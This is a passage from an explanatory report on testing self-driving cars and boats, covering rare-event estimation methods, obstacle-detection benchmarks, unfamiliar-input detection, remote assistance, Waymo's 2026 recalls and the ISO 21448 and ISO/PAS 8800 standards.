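The engineer starts with 1,000 random runs. Suppose 100 of them come within 5 metres. The method discards the others and makes 1,000 new runs by slightly varying those 100. It accepts or rejects each variation so that the new runs have the same distribution as ordinary random runs that come within 5 metres. If 100 of the new runs come within 2 metres, it repeats the process from those. If one run in ten passes each of the four levels, the last of which is a collision, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, from about 4,000 runs. Ordinary simulation would need a million runs to produce 100 collisions.

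If fixed levels are too far apart, no run may reach the next one. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) describes an adaptive version that sets the levels from the runs themselves. With 100 runs, the algorithm can replace the one furthest from failure at each step and multiply the estimate by 0.99. After 900 steps, the estimate is 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 8,500. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proved that the estimate is unbiased if the replacement runs come from exactly the right distribution, though in practice their distribution is usually only approximately right.

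*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) says that splitting handles many variables better than some other ways of finding a good test distribution, and that it has been used on driving software. Splitting works less well when failures come without warning. For example, a classifier might be 95% confident that a thrush is a thrush until the water hides its legs, and then switch to "duck". The earlier scores would not guide the method towards that picture. Splitting can also end up keeping only one kind of near-miss and discarding the runs that would have led to another.

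### Accelerated tests of driving software

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used importance sampling to estimate crash rates in traffic. In the simulations, the other cars usually drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network selects the moments and sets the probability of a dangerous move, and the importance weights correct for how much more common it makes these moves.

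Training the network is difficult because almost nothing that happens in ordinary traffic affects whether there is a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data. In one experiment, these moments made up 99.3% of all time steps.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 accelerated tests, each 400 metres long. In natural traffic, it crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million tests. After weighting, the accelerated tests gave the same crash rate as natural traffic, within the precision of the experiment. In natural traffic, estimating the rate to within 30% with 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million tests. The accelerated method needed about 91,000 tests, roughly 2,100 times fewer.

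They also drove a real car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks with virtual traffic around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million. These speed-ups leave out the simulations needed to train the network.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how the network is trained. In one variant, the network learned from the traffic it was currently producing. Crashes became much more common during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues could detect the error because they had also run more than 200 million tests in natural traffic. A developer who uses the method because running that many tests is impractical could not check the estimate this way.

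The experiments also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues say the method could be extended to conditions such as weather if engineers collect enough data on how often they occur. For birds on flooded roads, engineers would first need to measure how often vehicles encounter them.

### Newer results and criticisms

In October 2026 the same research group proposed independent safety tests in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The proposal combines a fixed set of known situations, like a driving test, with accelerated traffic that can produce failures nobody planned. *Part II* (2026) applies both methods to a recent version of Autoware in a simulated town.

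Autoware passed 6 of the 14 fixed tests and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. In the accelerated traffic, Autoware also sometimes stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a problem its developers then fixed. The researchers had first checked their simulated human drivers against Michigan's records, and the crash rates were close, at 2.93 and 3.00 per million miles.

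This is a useful check on the traffic model, but Autoware crashes too often to be a hard test of rare-event estimation. It crashes about once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulation would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. A match in the total crash rate also doesn't show that each dangerous situation occurs at the right frequency, since errors in different situations can cancel. And people may drive differently near an autonomous vehicle, as *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* points out, so records of human traffic may misrepresent how often the vehicle meets each situation.

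Liu and colleagues argue against testing only rare situations, citing a finding that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That share is high partly because most driving is ordinary. If 99% of driving were ordinary and 90% of crashes happened during it, the other 1% of driving would still have about 11 times as many crashes per mile.

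*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) studies a more reliable system, a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulations, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 ordinary simulations. By the rule of three, its crash rate in this situation and with these errors is below about 0.15%.

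They then tried two methods that search for failures, running 300 simulations with each after training. Adaptive stress testing, which looks for the likeliest failure, caused a collision in 94.6% of its simulations. A method based on a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, caused collisions in only 3.1%, but the errors involved were far more probable. Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash, because Warner and colleagues did not weight the results by how likely the errors were. They also set the errors to the largest that a sensor specification would allow, so even a weighted rate would describe a sensor at that limit.

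*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report a failure rate from chosen tests without evidence that it reflects the real world. The number of failures found can mislead for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 1,000 of these prevents as many failures as fixing one bug that causes a failure every five years. A search that ignores how often each bug causes failures in real use might find all 1,000 rare bugs but miss the more frequent one.

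Combining real and simulated results can reduce the test driving needed, but this also depends on how the tests are chosen. The method in *Sim2Val* (2025) assumes that all tests are independent draws from real use, while developers often collect the most interesting scenes on purpose. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it.

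### Situations that nobody has listed

An engineer can estimate the failure rate for landbirds on water because someone has named the situation, measured its exposure and tested the model on it. If nobody has measured the exposure, the tests still give a conditional failure rate, which is enough to compare two models but not to predict failures per mile. A situation that nobody has listed is left out of the sum, which amounts to assuming that it never causes a failure.

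The Good–Turing estimate can put a limit on this missing part. If an estimated 0.1% of encounters belong to unlisted situations, and the model might fail in all of them, the overall failure rate could be up to 10 in 10,000 higher than the sum. That is more than three times the whole failure rate in the importance-sampling example, and further tests of listed situations would not reduce this limit.

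Testing therefore needs a stopping rule that also depends on whether new situations are still appearing. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes one for driving simulations. Testing may stop when recent runs have covered few new situations and found few new kinds of failure, and the interval around the failure rate is narrow. The simulator must also produce few faulty runs, and every required condition must have been tested.

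After 100,000 runs, a developer may know the failure rate precisely for the situations in the simulator and still find a new kind of failure every few hundred runs. The count of new failures then shows that the list of known weaknesses is incomplete, which the interval can't show.

Using several indicators also guards against stopping too early. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) tested a stopping rule with two indicators on simulated cut-ins. The first indicator rose above the required 0.9 several times while a reference score showed that the search was still inadequate. The second kept the search going until 2,750 samples, when the reference score also reached 0.9.

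The rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate of an event that has not occurred during a test. If a fleet drives 3 million miles under normal conditions without meeting a new kind of situation, such situations arise less than about once per million miles, with 95% confidence. The developer has to choose the 3 million miles in advance, because someone who keeps driving until a stretch that long passes without a new situation will eventually find one by chance. The bound applies only to the roads and seasons in which the fleet drove or, in a simulator, to what the simulator can generate.

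## How deployed systems handle cases their training missed

A self-driving car or boat will eventually meet a situation that nobody anticipated, and it has to respond safely even if its perception model misidentifies an object. Correct identification often matters little for avoiding a collision. A boat that mistakes a floating thrush for a buoy will still steer around it, but one that mistakes the bird for open water will run it over. Engineers have several defences that don't depend on correct identification, but each can fail.

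### Detecting anything that is not open water

*LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023) tests obstacle detection on 4,006 images of lakes, rivers and seas, with a label for every pixel. The moving obstacles belong to eight classes: boats, row boats, paddle boards, buoys, swimmers, animals, floats and "other".

Žust and colleagues consider missing an obstacle worse than misnaming it. In one of their two tests, the model therefore only has to mark each pixel as water, sky or obstacle. An obstacle counts as found if the model marks more than 70% of its pixels as "obstacle". A model that can tell a thrush from the water could find the bird without having learned anything about thrushes.

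Researchers have since used the same images in competitions. The table compares the best model of 2023 with the winners that Kiefer, Žust and colleagues (2025), in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025*, and Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026), in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, describe:

| Best model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests, 2023 | 80.4% | 67.6% | 73.4% |
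| Main competition, 2025 | 88.0% | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| Competition for small onboard computers, 2026 | 69.7% | 62.6% | 66.0% |

The 2023 model missed about one obstacle in five, and about a third of its detections were false. A boat that keeps detecting obstacles in empty water will keep stopping. The model processed only about four images a second on a powerful graphics card. The 2026 competition required at least 30 a second on a small device that a boat could carry, and its winner did slightly worse than the previous year's winner, which had an F1 score of 67.1%.

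These figures cover all moving obstacles together, and the rate for animals may be lower. Žust and colleagues found that models often marked small buoys, swimmers and animals as water. In a related 2026 competition, models also had to classify the obstacles, and they again did worst on the smallest ones, which were also the most numerous.

Žust and Kristan (2024) explain part of this in *PanSR*. Many recent models choose a fixed number of promising points in the image, such as the 250 with the highest scores, and try to outline an object around each. A ship that covers 10,000 pixels can take nearly all of these points and leave none for a bird that covers 60. PanSR looks for the centre of each object instead, so a bird and a ship each provide one candidate. It had the best overall score in the 2026 comparison, although it still missed some small objects.

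Detecting obstacles without naming their class still requires varied training data. When Žust and colleagues trained their best network only on an older set of sea images, its F1 score fell from 73.4% to 40.2%, mostly because of false alarms. Even without having to recognize every kind of obstacle, the network still needed training images that showed water on rivers, in rain and with trees reflected in it.

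The second test in *LaRS* requires models to separate and name the obstacles. Such models can leave a region unlabeled when their confidence is low, and they did so for about 24% of their predictions on moving obstacles. When these regions were counted as obstacles, the best of these models reached an F1 score of 71.1%, close to the best result when naming was not required. It therefore makes sense for a collision-avoidance system to treat unlabeled regions as obstacles.

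### A second kind of sensor

Lidar can detect an object on the road without identifying it. Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures the object's speed. A thermal camera can pick out a warm bird in the dark.

In a talk reported in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, said that cameras, lidar and radar are "not backups to each other". Each contributes something the others lack, and together they protect against physical problems such as a leaf stuck to a camera. Dolgov argued that systems with weaker sensing improve quickly at first but level off before they are safe enough to drive without a person. He is not a neutral source, because Waymo has built its cars around all three sensors.

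A second sensor helps less if it misses the same objects as the first. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of small animals. If the misses are unrelated, the two together miss only 1%. If both miss the smallest and most distant animals, the figure could be as high as 10%. A half-submerged thrush is hard for both to detect because it covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses.

The system also has to combine the sensors well. In another of the 2026 boat competitions, models received camera, thermal and lidar data together. The organisers' model outlined moving obstacles with an overlap of 70.1% by day and 37.0% at night, where 100% would be a perfect outline. The three competing models scored between 7.4% and 35.4% at night. Thermal cameras and lidar do not need daylight, so they probably still recorded many of the obstacles that the models missed. However, the day and night images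 show different scenes, so darkness may not explain the whole drop.

If the lidar detects an object but the camera model classifies the scene as open water, a cautious system acts on the lidar reading. It will then also brake for spray, steam and drifting leaves. Tuning the system to ignore these may also make it ignore a small bird.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A system can also estimate how unfamiliar an image is and act more carefully when the estimate is high. One common rule uses the classifier's own confidence:

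s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

Here p_k(x) is the probability the classifier gives class k, calculated from raw scores z as p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The system flags the image if s(x) is above a chosen threshold.

The invented example below uses ten classes, including thrush and duck, and a threshold of 0.2:

| Image | Raw scores | Highest probability | s(x) | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa floating on a flood | All near 0 | 10% | 0.90 | Yes |
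| Thrush on a pond, moderate reliance on water | Duck 5, thrush 4, others 0 | 70% (duck) | 0.30 | Yes |
| Thrush on a pond, strong reliance on water | Duck 7, thrush 4, others 0 | 95% (duck) | 0.05 | No |

The rule flags the sofa because the sofa resembles none of the classes. It flags the thrush only if the classifier gives the bird's shape enough weight to lower its confidence. If the classifier has learned to rely heavily on water as a shortcut, it misclassifies the thrush with high confidence and the rule doesn't flag the image.

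Other rules measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images. They can fail on the thrush for a similar reason. The training data contains thousands of ponds and thousands of thrushes, so the distance may be small even though the combination is new.

Research on road obstacles has mostly addressed semantic shift, where objects belong to categories absent from training. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concentrates on such objects, including lost cargo. A method that detects them well may still miss a thrush on water.

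A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but also produce more false alarms. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a case the model can't handle, and the rule flags all of these but also 5% of ordinary images. The rule would then produce about 500 false alarms for every correct one. An ecologist with a few thousand photographs can check the flagged ones in an afternoon, but a car can't stop 500 times for each useful warning.

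### Slowing down and asking a person

A self-driving car can slow down when its confidence is low, which gives it more time to gather data and makes any collision less severe, but slowing down isn't always enough. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that on April 20, 2026, an empty car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on into it.

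The car's sensors and perception model had worked correctly in this case, but the car responded wrongly. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Narrowing the operating conditions in this way protects the cars but doesn't make them any better at handling a flood.

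Waymo and other companies also employ remote assistants, who look at a car's camera images and answer its questions. Koopman argues that robotaxis can't currently do without them outside very restricted conditions, and that the arrangement is safe only under four conditions:

1. The car has to know when to ask. Machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in unfamiliar situations, so this is far from solved.
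2. The assistant has to understand the situation, which may require looking back at earlier events. For example, the car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile before it asked for help.
3. The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds.
4. The company has to keep the assistant's mistakes rare through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car usually can't detect them.

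The thrush on the pond fails the first condition whenever the classifier labels it a duck, or detects nothing, with high confidence. The third condition is why a car often has to stop while it waits. Even at 10 mph, it would travel about 90 metres in 20 seconds. The school-bus incident of January 12 failed the fourth condition because the assistant gave the wrong answer to the car's query, which was the right one to send.

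If each of the four conditions held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about 81% of the time. Koopman points out that a power cut or an earthquake could make things worse, because many cars would ask for help at once.

Developers describe the arrangement differently. Waymo has compared it to phoning a friend, and says that its software stays in control of the car and doesn't rely solely on the assistant's answer. This is a safeguard when the car has other evidence, for instance if an assistant suggests a route and the lidar detects a wall. It is much weaker when the car asks because it can't tell whether a light is red, since the car then has little evidence to check the answer against. The changes in Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones included more remote assistance, which supports Koopman's view that assistants are part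 of the safety system.

Koopman goes further and says every self-driving incident in the news is a failure of one of the four conditions. That is true only if "failing to ask" includes every bad decision the software made alone, such as driving into water it had already detected.

### A duck in Austin

In spring 2026, a self-driving car from the Austin company Avride ran over and killed a duck that was nesting near Mueller Lake Park. Landymore (2026) reports in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* that, according to a resident, the car didn't slow down and the person in the driver's seat had no hands on the wheel. The resident also said the car had run a stop sign, which Avride denied, citing the vehicle's data. The company said it was still investigating.

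Avride has given no technical cause. The perception model may have missed the duck or classified it as litter, perhaps because a water bird on land was unfamiliar, the reverse of the thrush on the pond. Or the model may have recognized the duck, and the driving software may still not have braked, perhaps because the duck was small or another car was close behind. More training images of ducks on roads would help with the perception errors, but not if the model had already recognized the duck.

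Avride temporarily kept its cars off the roads around the lake. Like Waymo's interim measure for floods, this only helps in known locations, so it doesn't protect animals elsewhere.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

The causes of Waymo's freeway recalls are clearer, though still not fully understood. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix on April 11 and 19 in which its cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction.

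Waymo attributes the defect to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both, and only the first of these is a failure of perception.

The seven cars also show that cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistakes, so engineers can't treat a fleet as thousands of independent drivers. Seven people might also misread a confusing row of cones, but they would differ in attention and experience.

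Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating them on June 16 and finished by June 29. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures.

The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo made a change on November 6 to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on November 9.

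California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited three cars that entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets, the second time in 2026 that it had halted them in California. On November 19, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy and said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

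As with the school buses, the later incidents show that the update wasn't sufficient. It may still have reduced failures, but outsiders can't tell because they can't work out the failure rate before and after it.

Unlike floating thrushes, closed lanes and traffic cones are common, and Waymo had known about the problem since April. But the arrangement of cones, signs, lorries and traffic varies, as do the competing hazards that the software has to weigh.

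A second recall, filed the same day, followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions and that something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Because the car had already responded to the officer, a lack of police officers in the training data is unlikely to explain the collision.

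### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had five, the real reduction would still be between about 88% and 98% after allowing for chance. It is harder to tell whether Waymo's comparison is fair, which depends on whether the human figure covers similar roads, weather and times of day.

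Even if the figure is exactly right, the cars could still perform very poorly around closed lanes. One reason is that the figure counts only crashes. Eleven cars entered closed lanes in October and November without hitting anyone, so these events add nothing to the crash rate. They are also weak evidence of how dangerous it is to enter a closed lane, because 11 entries without a collision rule out only a collision risk above about 24% per entry. The evidence is even weaker if several entries happened at the same place.

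The other reason is that closed lanes make up a small share of driving. In this invented example, human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles, and one mile in 100,000 runs past a closed freeway lane:

| Part of the 100 million miles | Miles | Serious crashes, human drivers | Serious crashes, driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past closed lanes | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.2 |
| Everywhere else | 99,999,000 | 20 | 1 |
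| Total | 100,000,000 | 20 | 1.2 |

The fleet is 1,000 times as dangerous as human drivers near closed lanes but has 94% fewer serious crashes overall. A passenger choosing between a driverless car and a taxi could reasonably go by the overall figure. The figure for closed lanes matters more to someone repairing the road, and California acted because of the danger to construction zones. Keeping the cars off freeways until Waymo has a fix removes this risk and preserves most of the benefit, since the cars can still drive on other roads.

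### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken. A working camera and a working model that together miss a bird are an example. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle behaves dangerously in them:

| | Known | Unknown |
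|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A duck crossing a dry road, if the car has passed tests on it | An odd scene that nobody has tried but the car would handle |
| **Unsafe** | Closed freeway lanes, after the first incidents | A thrush on a flooded road, if the car would fail and nobody has tested it |

The developer must shrink both unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing turns unknown scenarios into known ones, and design changes or tighter operating conditions make the known ones safe. Waymo's June update was supposed to make closed lanes a known and safe scenario, but after the cars' behaviour in November, closed lanes again counted as unsafe.

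Under the standard, the developer needs different evidence for each unsafe group. For known scenarios, the developer identifies the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or standing water, and tests the vehicle under them. Nobody can write a specific test for an unknown scenario, so the developer has to use broader methods, including long drives on varied routes and simulations with randomly combined conditions. The developer sets a target for the rate of dangerous behaviour, justifies it, and shows that the vehicle meets it. After release, the developer has to keep watching for dangers that the tests missed.

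ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, adds requirements for training data. It treats a dataset much like other safety-related parts, with written requirements, a design, checks and maintenance. The developer must also analyse how gaps or errors in the data could lead to dangerous behaviour. For a car that will drive near lakes, a requirement might call for images of small animals on standing water, at several distances and in poor light. Checking the dataset against that requirement would reveal any shortage of these images, even if the dataset contained many images of birds.

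Someone still has to think of each requirement, and no developer can write one for each of millions of combinations. Reports from vehicles in service can reveal some of the cases developers missed, but a car that drives over a bird without detecting it may record nothing unusual. In Austin, the first report of the dead duck was a resident's post in a neighbourhood Facebook group.
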